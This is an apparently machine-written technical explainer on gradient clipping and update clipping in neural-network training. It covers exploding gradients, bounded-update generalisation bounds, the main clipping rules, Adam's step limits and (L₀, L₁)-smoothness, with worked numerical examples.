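# Gradient clipping, update clipping and the generalisation of trained models

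## Training steps, the generalisation gap and the idea of a bounded update

Gradient clipping is a technique for training neural networks and other machine-learning models. Training changes a model in many small steps, and clipping limits how large a step one unusual piece of data can cause. Engineers adopted it because training some networks failed without it. Theorists later took an interest because a limit on the size of every step is a useful assumption in proofs about how a model will perform on data it was not trained on.

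### Training as a series of steps

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. We write w for the list of parameters and d for its length, which is in the billions for a large language model. A loss function scores the model's error on a single example z, such as an image with its correct label, and a lower score is better. The training loss is the average score over the n examples in the training set. Training searches for parameters that make this average small.

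The gradient is a vector of d numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how steep the loss is at the current point.

Computing the gradient over all n examples at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a mini-batch of B examples at random, averages their gradients into a vector g, and makes the move

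wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. SGD repeats this T times. Because each mini-batch is a random sample, gₜ is only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the full training set.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the first mini-batch gives the gradient (3, 4), whose norm is 5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, SGD moves the parameters a distance of 0.5. If the next mini-batch gives (3000, 4000), SGD moves them a distance of 500. Gradient clipping prevents such large steps by shrinking any gradient whose norm exceeds a chosen threshold c to norm c, while keeping its direction. With c = 5, the second step is also 0.5 long. Optimisers such as Adam build their steps from many past gradients and scale the step separately for each parameter. For these, an engineer can instead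 cap the size of the finished step direction, which is called update clipping.

### Training loss, new data and the gap

A low training loss is only a means to an end, since a model with enough parameters can memorise its training set. What matters is the population risk, the expected loss on new data from the source that supplied the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would take the whole source, so in practice researchers estimate it with the test loss, the average loss on examples that they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training loss. (Some authors subtract the other way round. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, do so, but their theorems limit the size of the gap whatever its sign.)

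The population risk is the training loss plus the gap, so a small gap is good only if the training loss is also small. For example, suppose a hypothetical image classifier A has a training loss of 0.10 and a test loss of 0.40, while classifier B has a training loss of 0.60 and a test loss of 0.65. B's gap of 0.05 is a sixth of A's gap of 0.30, but A is much better because its test loss is lower. A model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a gap of about zero, but it is useless as a classifier.

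A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the gap. Someone might prove that model B's gap is at most 0.9, and a sharper proof might lower that limit to 0.5, but the gap would still be 0.05 and the test loss 0.65. So "clipping improves generalisation" could refer to the test loss, the gap or the bound, and evidence that clipping improves one does not show that it improves the others.

### Exploding gradients

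Clipping began as a fix for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights to an internal state at each step. Computing the gradient requires tracing each weight's effect back through all those steps, and the repeated multiplication can make the result very large. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduced the problem to one weight w that multiplies the state x at every step, with no input. After t steps the state is x₀wᵗ, and its derivative with respect to w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹. With x₀ = 1 and 50 steps, the derivative is about 0.29 when w = 0.9 and about 5,300 when w = 1.1.

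Mikolov (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in a text. In rare cases, the gradients grew so large during backpropagation that they overwrote the network's weights with meaningless values. To prevent this, Mikolov clipped the error gradients that accumulate in the hidden units to the range from −15 to 15, and reported that these models could not have been trained successfully on large data sets without this limit. The thesis includes runs on up to 400 million words.

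Pascanu and colleagues explained the trick geometrically. In the one-weight network, the second derivative explodes along with the first, so the slope is huge and changes abruptly. They pictured the loss as a wide valley with a steep wall along one side. An ordinary SGD step taken at the wall throws the parameters far across the valley and can undo much of the earlier progress, whereas a short step in the same direction leaves them on the smooth ground beside the wall, where training can continue. Mikolov's limit acts on each entry separately, which can change the gradient's direction. Pascanu and colleagues instead rescaled the whole vector to a threshold norm, so each step still heads downhill for the current mini-batch, although they found that the two variants behave similarly in practice. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2013, and "gradient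 clipping" now usually means rescaling by the norm. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) lists successful applications of clipping that include training GPT language models and differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example.

The 2012 experiments also provide a real example to compare with the two invented classifiers. Pascanu and colleagues trained recurrent networks with and without clipping, keeping the other settings fixed, to predict the next notes in three collections of music and the next character in English text. The gaps given here are calculated by subtraction from the losses they reported.

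| Data | Training loss, unclipped | Test loss, unclipped | Gap, unclipped | Training loss, clipped | Test loss, clipped | Gap, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano-midi.de (music) | 6.87 | 7.56 | 0.69 | 6.81 | 7.53 | 0.72 |
| Nottingham (music) | 3.67 | 3.80 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.48 | 0.27 |
| MuseData (music) | 8.25 | 7.11 | −1.14 | 6.54 | 7.00 | 0.46 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | 1.46 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

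Clipping lowered the test loss and widened the gap in all four rows. The difference on Piano-midi.de is too small to mean much, and the negative gap on MuseData suggests that its test pieces were easier than its training pieces. The pattern is clear on Nottingham, where the gap doubled while the test loss fell. The networks had been failing to fit even their training data, and clipping let them fit it.

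### What it means for a step to be bounded

Theorists' interest in clipping began with a thought experiment. Two training runs start from the same point and use the same random draws, but their training sets differ in one example. If the runs end with nearly the same model, no single example had much influence, and the model cannot have memorised much. Hardt and colleagues used this idea to bound the generalisation gap of SGD. With mini-batches of one example, both runs process the same data at most steps, but each step has a 1/n chance of landing on the example that differs, where n is the size of the training set. The two runs then follow unrelated gradients, and the proof needs a limit on how far apart such a step can push them.

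Their proof uses a property of the update rule, which computes the next parameters from the current ones. A rule is σ-bounded if it moves the parameters by at most σ, whatever their current values. The distance between two runs that follow σ-bounded rules can therefore grow by at most 2σ in one step. Without this bound, a single unusual example could move one run arbitrarily far from the other, and this kind of proof would fail.

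The ceiling on the size of an update traditionally comes from assuming that the loss is Lipschitz with constant G, meaning that the norm of its gradient is at most G at every point. An SGD step then moves the parameters by at most ηG. Theorists often also assume that the loss is smooth with constant β, meaning that its gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. In the thought experiment, smoothness handles the steps on which both runs process the same example, because it keeps the two gradients close while the runs are still close together.

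Two losses for a single parameter w and a target y show that being Lipschitz and being smooth are separate conditions. The squared loss ½(w − y)² is smooth with β = 1, but it is not Lipschitz because its gradient, w − y, grows without limit as w moves away from y. The absolute loss |w − y| is Lipschitz with G = 1 because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at w = y, but it is not smooth because the slope jumps there.

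The loss of a neural network may not be smooth or Lipschitz. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) describes a long-standing mismatch in which researchers assume smoothness when they analyse optimisers, then test them on networks whose losses are not smooth. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves that smoothness can fail even for a single neuron. The neuron outputs wx + b when that number is positive and zero otherwise, and its loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target. When the input and target are both 1, the gradient has a norm of about 1.41 just on the positive side of the boundary and is exactly zero just on the other side. The difference stays at about 1.41 however close the two points are, so no finite β satisfies the smoothness condition. The loss is not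 Lipschitz either, because its gradient keeps growing as the neuron's output grows. But the gradient changes smoothly while the parameters stay on one side of the boundary, so a particular training run may behave well even though the loss as a whole does not.

This is why the assumption is stated in terms of the training run. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, partly did this. They assumed a limit L on the step direction before multiplication by the learning rate, and gave the clipped gradient as one example, but still required the limit to hold at every possible value of the parameters. Fu and Zheng (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Iterative Learning Algorithms with Bounded Updates*, dropped that requirement. They define an algorithm as having bounded updates if every step direction it takes during training has norm at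 most L, whichever training set it receives from the data source. This condition applies only to the parameters that training visits, and it depends on both the algorithm and the loss, whereas the Lipschitz condition depends only on the loss.

As worded, their definition allows L to differ from one training set to the next. Almost any run that did not blow up would then satisfy it, because a finite list of steps always has a longest one. The theorem they build on the definition uses a single L for all training sets, and the definition doesn't rule out much unless it is read that way.

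The squared loss shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the targets y all lie between −1 and 1, and SGD starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1 and one example per step. Each step replaces w with 0.9w + 0.1y, so w stays between −1 and 1 and the gradient w − y never exceeds 2 in size. Training therefore has bounded updates with L = 2 under Fu and Zheng's definition, which only considers points that training reaches. But the loss is not Lipschitz, and the update rule is not σ-bounded for any σ, because the step can be arbitrarily large when w is far from the targets. From w = 1,000,000, it would be about 100,000. If the targets instead come from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, no single L works for every training set.

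Clipping removes the difficulty. With a threshold of c = 1, every step in the example is at most 0.1 long, whatever the starting point and target, so the clipped rule is σ-bounded with σ = ηc and also has bounded updates with L = c. Fu and Zheng state the general result that SGD with gradient clipping, like any algorithm with update clipping, has bounded updates for every loss function and every data source. Hardt and colleagues had already remarked that clipping directly limits the Lipschitz constant in their bounds. Strictly speaking, clipping limits the step and does not change how steep the loss is.

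Clipping can force training to satisfy a theorem's assumption, but this does not guarantee that the model will do well on new data, and researchers disagree about what clipping contributes there. From the results in the table, Pascanu and colleagues concluded that clipping solves an optimisation problem and "does not act as a regularizer", meaning a device that limits overfitting to the training set. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view, that clipped SGD "acts as regularization by capping gradient updates". It derives a bound on the generalisation gap for clipped SGD, but concedes that the method's stability "remains underexplored". Fu and Zheng left the comparison between clipped and unclipped training to future work. It is still an open question whether clipping tightens the bounds that theorists can prove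 on the generalisation gap, and whether it changes the trained model in a way that affects performance on new data.

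## The clipping rules and what each one bounds

The most common clipping rule rescales any gradient with norm above c to norm c. Clipping rules differ in which quantity they cap and in whether they cap it before or after the optimiser processes the gradient. A proof that needs a fixed limit on every step direction works for only some of these rules.

### Capping the whole gradient or each entry

The standard rule, in the form that Pascanu and colleagues gave it, replaces the gradient g with

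clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Engineers call this global-norm clipping because the norm covers all the model's parameters together. If one entry is huge, clipping therefore shrinks all the others too. With c = 1, the gradient (0.5, 97) becomes about (0.005, 1).

Coordinate-wise clipping limits each entry to the range from −c to c, so with c = 1, (0.5, 97) becomes (0.5, 1). This keeps the small entry but changes the vector's direction. It also bounds the norm much more loosely than norm clipping does, because a vector with d entries of size c has norm c√d. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the threshold.

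Clipping the entries of a finished gradient preserves their signs, so the step still points downhill on the current mini-batch, as it does with norm clipping. Mikolov had instead clipped the error signals during backpropagation, which can change the final gradient so that the step may no longer point downhill.

### Caps relative to the size of the weights

Pascanu and colleagues suggested setting c by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and found that the exact value mattered little. But in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) found that stability when training image classifiers depended so strongly on the threshold that they had to retune it whenever they changed the depth, the batch size or the learning rate.

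They reasoned that a step is dangerous when it is large compared with the weights it changes. Their rule, adaptive gradient clipping, works on one row of a weight matrix at a time. Write wᵣ for the weights in row r and gᵣ for their gradient. Whenever ‖gᵣ‖ exceeds λ‖wᵣ‖, the rule replaces gᵣ with

λ ‖wᵣ‖ · gᵣ/‖gᵣ‖

where λ is a small number such as 0.01. (The rule counts any ‖wᵣ‖ below 0.001 as 0.001, since otherwise weights that start at zero could never move.) Brock and colleagues also considered capping whole layers at a time, but found that rows worked better.

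A plain SGD step can then change a row by at most the fraction ηλ of its size. In one of Brock and colleagues' settings, η was 1.6 and λ was 0.01, which allows a change of 1.6% per step before momentum. The cap is relative to the row's size, so it loosens as the weights grow. A row that grew by 1.6% at every step would be about 8 million times larger after 1,000 steps, and the cap on its gradient would have grown by the same factor. Brock and colleagues also left the final layer unclipped because this worked better, so their version does not limit the size of the whole step.

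### Caps on singular values

Most of a neural network's parameters are in weight matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is a matrix of the same shape. One can write any matrix A as U diag(σ₁, …, σ_q) Vᵀ, where q is the smaller of its two dimensions. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and the singular values σ₁, …, σ_q are the factors by which A stretches inputs along each direction. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. The ordinary norm, which treats the entries as one long vector, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

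Spectral clipping caps each singular value and leaves the directions alone:

clip(A) = U diag(min(σ₁, c), …, min(σ_q, c)) Vᵀ

Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues (2026) proposed spectral clipping in *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* after an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model. They computed gradients on text to which the model assigned high probability, then replaced a few tokens with ones to which it assigned almost none. A few of the largest singular values rose sharply, and the rest barely changed. In *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) found similar spikes during the training of language models. They took the gradient of a very large batch as the true signal. The spikes were almost at right angles to its main directions, which suggests that the spikes were noise.

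Suppose the singular values are 100, 1 and 1, and c = 1. Global-norm clipping divides everything by about 100 and leaves 1, 0.01 and 0.01, so the two smaller values, which are the useful part of the gradient, nearly vanish. Spectral clipping leaves 1, 1 and 1, but it caps the ordinary norm less tightly, at c√q. A vector has a single singular value, equal to its norm, so spectral clipping and norm clipping are the same for vectors.

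Computing every singular value at every step is slow, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues compute and clip only the largest few. This preserves the guarantee only if no others exceed the threshold. Jiang and colleagues use an approximation built from matrix multiplications.

### Clipping the batch or each example

All the rules so far can act on the average gradient of a mini-batch. This is batch clipping, the usual practice. Per-example clipping computes a separate gradient for each of the B examples, clips each one, and then averages:

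batch clipping: clip((g₁ + … + g_B)/B)

per-example clipping: (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B))/B

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, analysed per-example clipping with one fixed threshold for all examples. This method is best known from differentially private training, which adds noise to the average of the clipped gradients.

Suppose three of the four examples in a mini-batch have the gradient (1, 0), and the fourth, an outlier, has (0, 97). Their average is (0.75, 24.25), with a norm of about 24.3. With a threshold of c = 1, batch clipping scales this average to about (0.03, 1.00), which limits the step's length but leaves it pointing almost entirely in the outlier's direction. Per-example clipping shrinks the outlier to (0, 1) before averaging and gives (0.75, 0.25).

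Replacing the outlier with (0, −97) changes the batch-clipped result from (0.03, 1.00) to (0.03, −1.00), a difference of almost exactly 2. The per-example result changes from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.75, −0.25), a difference of 0.5. In general, two vectors of norm at most c can differ by up to 2c, so replacing one example can change a batch-clipped gradient by that much. Per-example clipping limits the change to 2c/B, because only one of the B terms in the average changes.

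In the thought experiment with two training sets that differ in one example, the important quantity is how much that example can change the average gradient. Batch clipping limits this change, but the limit doesn't shrink as the batch size B grows. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant G, one example can change the unclipped average by at most 2G/B. Clipping never moves two vectors further apart, so this smaller limit still holds after batch clipping. Without the Lipschitz assumption, only per-example clipping provides the factor of 1/B.

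*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) clips in groups. It applies this to reinforcement learning for language models, where a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward that a response will earn. The paper splits each batch of B responses into mini-batches of m, clips the gradient of each mini-batch, and shows under idealised assumptions that one outlier's influence on the average clipped gradient is at most proportional to m. By the same arithmetic as before, the limit is 2cm/B. In two of the paper's three tasks, the batch had 512 responses in four mini-batches of 128, which gives c/2. This limit leaves out the outlier's effect on later gradients, which arises because the critic takes a step after each mini-batch. Smaller groups also average away less of the ordinary noise.

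Per-example clipping requires a gradient norm for every example, which used to take a lot of computation. Nobile and Grohs (2026) write in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* that researchers had therefore used it only for privacy so far. They argue that newer ways of computing the norms make it practical for other uses. They give the k-th example in the batch a threshold of c·k^(1/p), where p lies between 1 and 2 and is lower when extreme gradients are more common. With p = 2 and a batch of 64, the thresholds run from c to 8c. Replacing the last example can then change the average gradient by up to c/4, compared with c/32 under a single threshold of c.

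### Clipping the finished update

Update clipping acts on the optimiser's finished step direction, u′. Fu and Zheng write it as

u = u′ · min(1, L/‖u′‖)

For plain SGD, u′ is the mini-batch gradient, so this formula gives the same steps as gradient clipping when L = c. This observation is Fu and Zheng's entire proof that SGD with gradient clipping has bounded updates.

Momentum breaks the equality. A common version of SGD adds each new gradient to 0.9 times the previous direction. If every clipped gradient has norm at most c, the norm of the direction can grow to c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10c. The updates are still bounded, but L is 10c instead of the c that update clipping with the same threshold would give.

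Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, had introduced a version of update clipping for an optimiser of that name, which they designed to use less memory than Adam. It treats each weight matrix or vector separately and computes

u = u′ / max(1, RMS(u′)/s)

where RMS(u′) is the root mean square of the entries of u′ and s is a threshold. The root mean square equals the norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the norm of the whole step direction can reach s√d. A limit of this kind keeps the typical entry at a fixed size however large the model is, but a limit on the norm does not, since a fixed L forces the typical entry to shrink as the model grows.

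Jiang and colleagues also apply spectral clipping to the finished update, and optionally to the gradient. They combine it with weight decay, which subtracts a small multiple ηλ of the weights at every step (here λ is the strength of the decay). If the update's spectral norm never exceeds c, the spectral norm of the weight matrix cannot exceed c/λ, unless it started higher. The rule therefore limits the size of the weights as well as the size of each update. The decay term is not clipped, though, so it has to be included separately when bounding the full step.

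### Adam's built-in limit

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which are unrelated to the smoothness constant β. Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the resulting bias toward zero. The step direction is the corrected m divided by the sum of the square root of the corrected v and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

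Kingma and Ba point out that the scale of the gradients cancels in Adam's update. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies m by 10 and v by 100, so the square root of v also grows by a factor of 10 and the step stays the same. If every gradient in a run exceeds the clipping threshold c, Adam receives c·g/‖g‖ at every step. The factor c cancels, so halving the threshold doesn't change Adam's steps. With plain SGD, it would halve the size of every step.

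The threshold also doesn't limit the length of Adam's steps. On the first step, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so the direction has an entry of 1 or −1 for every parameter with a nonzero gradient. In a model with a million parameters, the direction has a norm of about 1,000, whether c is 1 or 0.001. Shazeer and Stern warned more generally that, after gradient clipping, per-parameter scaling can still push the update past the threshold.

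Adam does have a limit of its own, which holds without any clipping. Fu and Zheng derive it by writing out the two averages for one parameter as sums over past gradients:

|mₜ| ≤ (1 − β₁) Σ β₁ⁱ |gₜ₋ᵢ|

vₜ = (1 − β₂) Σ β₂ⁱ gₜ₋ᵢ²

Split β₁ⁱ into (β₁/√β₂)ⁱ times (√β₂)ⁱ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of squares of the factors, then gives

Σ β₁ⁱ |gₜ₋ᵢ| ≤ √(Σ (β₁²/β₂)ⁱ) · √(Σ β₂ⁱ gₜ₋ᵢ²)

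The last factor is √vₜ divided by √(1 − β₂), so √vₜ cancels when we divide by it. The remaining sum is a geometric series that never exceeds 1/(1 − β₁²/β₂). The result is

|mₜ|/√vₜ ≤ (1 − β₁) / (√(1 − β₂) · √(1 − β₁²/β₂))

At the default settings this is 0.1/(0.0316 × 0.435), so no parameter can move by more than about 7.3 learning rates in one step. Fu and Zheng leave out the bias corrections, but at these settings they only make the early steps smaller. A parameter approaches the limit if its gradient keeps the same sign and grows by 11% at every step for a long time.

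Kingma and Ba gave a lower figure, about 3.2 learning rates, for the case they considered most extreme, in which the gradient is zero at every step except the current one. But the step can be larger than this. If two equal gradients follow a long run of zeros, m is 0.19 and v is about 0.002 (taking each gradient as 1), and the step is already 4.2 learning rates. In ordinary training, steps are usually around one learning rate or less.

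Since each of the d parameters can contribute up to 7.3, the norm of Adam's step direction is at most 7.3√d. Fu and Zheng write the limit with d in place of √d, which is correct but far looser. For a model with a billion parameters, 7.3√d is about 230,000 and 7.3d is 7.3 billion. They also give per-parameter limits of one learning rate for Adagrad and 1/√(1 − β₂) learning rates for RMSprop, which is 31.6 at β₂ = 0.999.

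Their proposition is that all three have bounded updates for every loss function and data source, provided d stays constant. They concede that people don't train large models this way, because the number of parameters usually rises with the amount of data. L then rises too, so a generalisation bound proportional to L gets weaker as the model grows.

### A spike in the gradients

If Adam's steps are bounded even without clipping, then clipping its gradients must have some other effect, which an example with one parameter can show. Suppose the parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and v are both 1 and every step is one learning rate long. The gradient then jumps to 100 for one step and returns to 1.

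At the spike, m jumps to 10.9 and v to about 11, and the step is 10.9/√11, or 3.3 learning rates. That is hardly a catastrophe. But the two averages forget the spike at very different speeds. After k more steps,

m = 1 + 9.9 × 0.9ᵏ

v = 1 + 10 × 0.999ᵏ

Within 50 steps, m is almost back to 1 but v is still above 10, so Adam keeps dividing a normal gradient by a number that is more than three times too large.

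| Steps after the spike | No clipping | Gradient clipping, c = 1 | Update clipping, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |

Without clipping, steps stay between 0.3 and 0.4 of their normal length for about 600 steps and take about 1,200 to return to half. In total, the parameter travels about 1,500 normal steps less than it would have without the spike. Gradient clipping prevents this completely, because the spike enters both averages as 1. Update clipping removes the long steps at the start but not the short steps that follow, because it acts after the division and v still contains the spike.

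The reverse case favours update clipping. Suppose the gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then rises to 1 and stays there. Gradient clipping with a threshold of 1 never changes it. But v still reflects the earlier, tiny gradients, so the step size grows for a dozen steps until it reaches 6.6 learning rates, close to Adam's limit. Update clipping at L = 1 would limit each step to one learning rate.

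Shazeer and Stern had this second problem. With β₂ = 0.999, the updates to a weight matrix in a translation model were often larger or smaller than intended, while with β₂ = 0.9 they stayed close to the intended size. They blamed the oversized updates for the instability they had seen when training without a gradual increase in the learning rate. Unstable training did not explain the large updates, because the sizes also fluctuated in stable runs. Adafactor drops the average m to save memory, which makes a cap more important because the limit on an update rises from 7.3 learning rates to 31.6, the same as RMSprop's.

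Both examples are simplified, since real gradients are noisy and a global threshold acts on all parameters at once. They still show why the description "Adam with clipping" is of little use unless the reader knows what was clipped.

### Optimisers with steps of a fixed size

Some optimisers need no cap because they discard the size of the gradient. Normalised SGD uses the step direction g/‖g‖, which always has norm 1. Sign methods use 1 or −1 for each parameter, according to the sign of its gradient or of a running average of its gradients, so the norm over d parameters is √d. Muon, which is for weight matrices, sets all the singular values of a running average of the gradient matrix to 1, giving UVᵀ. Scion can use a different rule of this kind for each layer. *Generalized Gradient Norm Clipping & Non-Euclidean (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested Scion on language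 models, using signs for the first and last layers and the singular-value rule for those in between, with a fixed radius for each layer.

Muon, normalised SGD and sign methods are what clipping rules become when the threshold is low enough to clip everything. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the threshold c is below the smallest singular value, spectral clipping sets every singular value to c, and dividing by c gives Muon's direction. In the same way, norm clipping becomes normalised SGD and coordinate-wise clipping becomes a sign method.

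If every step has the same length, training can keep jumping over the minimum. For example, take the loss ½w² and normalised SGD with steps of 0.1. From w = 0.05, training jumps to −0.05 and back indefinitely, unless the learning rate falls. Clipping avoids this because the gradient drops below the threshold near the minimum, and the steps shrink with it. Pethick and colleagues therefore built clipped versions of the sign and spectral methods. Their clipped sign step is min(ρ, |g₁| + … + |g_d|) · sign(g), where ρ is a fixed radius, and their clipped spectral step is min(ρ, σ₁ + … + σ_q) · UVᵀ. The clipped spectral step gives all the singular values the same size, whereas the spectral clipping of Yukhimchuk and colleagues lowers only those above the threshold. Brock and colleagues drew a similar contrast with LARS, an optimiser that always sets the size of a layer's update to a fixed fraction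 of the size of its weights, whereas adaptive gradient clipping sets only a maximum.

The table compares the rules on a single 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, which has a million parameters. It gives the largest step each rule allows, before multiplying by the learning rate, when every threshold is 1. All the rules clip the gradient of plain SGD except Adafactor's, which clips the finished update.

| Rule | Largest entry | Spectral norm | Ordinary norm |
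|---|---|---|---|
| Global-norm clipping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral clipping | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Coordinate-wise clipping | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adafactor's update clipping | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adam without clipping | 7.3 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Normalised SGD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign methods | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 | 32 |

Jiang and colleagues also give a lower limit on the spectral norm of a sign update, which is about 32 for a matrix of this shape. Capping the entries alone therefore cannot keep the norm small.

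The L in Fu and Zheng's definition is a limit on the ordinary norm. A threshold of 1 gives an L of 1 under global-norm clipping and 32 under spectral clipping, while unclipped Adam has an L of 7,300. These are worst cases. A real run may stay far below them, but a proof that uses only L cannot take that into account.

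## How a clipped step differs from an unclipped one

The limit L caps the length of each step, but where the steps lead depends on whether training clips an exact gradient, computed over the whole training set, or an estimate from a few sampled examples. Clipping an exact gradient changes only the speed of training, while clipping estimates can also move the point where training stops.

### Clipping an exact gradient

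Because norm clipping keeps the gradient's direction, clipping the exact gradient g amounts to gradient descent with a variable learning rate. The rate is η when ‖g‖ is at most the threshold c, and ηc/‖g‖ otherwise.

A stationary point is where the gradient is zero, such as a minimum of the loss. Clipping leaves a zero gradient at zero and never turns a nonzero gradient into zero, so clipped and unclipped training have the same stationary points. The two runs can still end at different stationary points if the loss has several, because a long step may leave a valley that a short step would stay in.

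Clipping can slow descent. Take the loss ½w² with η = 0.1 and start at w = 100. Unclipped gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9 at each step and gets below 1 in 44 steps. With c = 1, each clipped step moves w by only 0.1, so it takes 990 steps to reach 1.

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich worked out this cost for any threshold in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*. Let F be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its lowest possible value. After T steps, the average gradient norm is at most a constant times

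√(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTc)

The bound for unclipped gradient descent has only the first term. The term that clipping adds shrinks faster as T grows, and clipping at most doubles the bound if c is at least as large as the target gradient norm. Clipping slows training most on losses like ½w², where unclipped steps each close a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, because it makes the early steps constant in length.

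Clipping can prevent divergence. *Stability and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Clipping* (Mai and Johansson, 2021) gives the example of the loss w⁴/4 + εw²/2, where ε is small and positive, with a learning rate of 1/k at step k. Starting from w = 2 and ignoring the ε term, unclipped gradient descent moves to −6, then 102, then about −354,000. Its distance from the minimum grows at least as fast as k factorial, even though the learning rate is falling and the gradient is exact. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, the run goes from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.46. Mai and Johansson prove that, for losses that grow at least quadratically away from the minimum, the expected squared distance of clipped SGD from the minimum grows no faster than the sum of the learning rates, which is logarithmic in k for rates of 1/k.

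### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Clipping can slow training down or speed it up, depending on how the curvature of the loss varies. On the loss ½βw², whose curvature is β everywhere, each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηβ, so training diverges if η is above 2/β. If the curvature varies, a fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved region that training crosses, and it stays that small even if the loss is much flatter afterwards.

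Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, proposed a condition for losses of this kind. A loss f is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖

The left side is the largest curvature at w in any direction, and the constants L₀ and L₁ are unrelated to the update limit L. Ordinary smoothness is the case where L₁ = 0 and L₀ = β. A positive L₁ lets the curvature rise with the gradient. For example, the loss w⁴/4 has curvature 3w² and a gradient of size |w|³. No single β bounds this curvature for all w, but 3w² never exceeds 4 + |w|³, so the loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1.

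The condition suggests a learning rate of about 1/(L₀ + L₁‖g‖). This is nearly constant when the gradient is small and falls in proportion to 1/‖g‖ when it is large, which is roughly what clipping does. With c = L₀/L₁ and η = 1/(2L₀), the clipped learning rate is always between half the suggested value and the full value.

An example shows how much this can save. On w⁴/4 with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1, these formulas give c = 4 and η = 1/8. From w = 10, clipped gradient descent takes 17 steps of length 0.5 to get to 1.5 and then about 390 unclipped steps to get down to 0.1, or about 410 in all. Without clipping, any fixed learning rate above 0.02 diverges from w = 10. At 0.019, training needs about 2,600 steps. From w = 100, the highest safe rate is a hundred times lower and training takes about 260,000 steps, while clipped training needs only about 590. (A lucky fixed rate can jump straight to the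 minimum, but nobody could count on finding it.)

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Write ε for the target gradient norm. Their upper limit on the number of clipped steps is

20L₀F/ε² + 20·max(1, L₁²)·F/L₀

On some losses, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate provably needs at least about L₁MF/(8ε²(log M + 1)) steps, where M is the largest gradient norm anywhere the loss is no higher than at the start. The bound for clipped training does not depend on M, so clipping can be faster by an arbitrarily large factor if the starting point is bad enough. Because of the constants in the two bounds, they do not show a difference at M = 1,000 when L₀ = L₁ = 1 and ε is small, but at M = 1,000,000 they show that fixed-rate training needs more than 400 times as many steps. The theorem covers only fixed learning rates, so a schedule that starts low and rises later might do as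 well as clipping.

The evidence that real networks satisfy (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is mixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated curvature and gradient norm while training a recurrent language model and ResNet20, an image classifier. The two rose and fell together in the language model's standard training, which uses clipping, but not in the classifier's, which doesn't. When the researchers trained the classifier with clipping and a high learning rate, the relationship also appeared. Their explanation is that clipping lets training cross sharply curved regions, while unclipped training needs a low learning rate to stay stable and remains where the curvature hardly varies. If so, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness partly describes the regions that clipping lets training reach, and it can't fully explain why clipping was needed in the first place.

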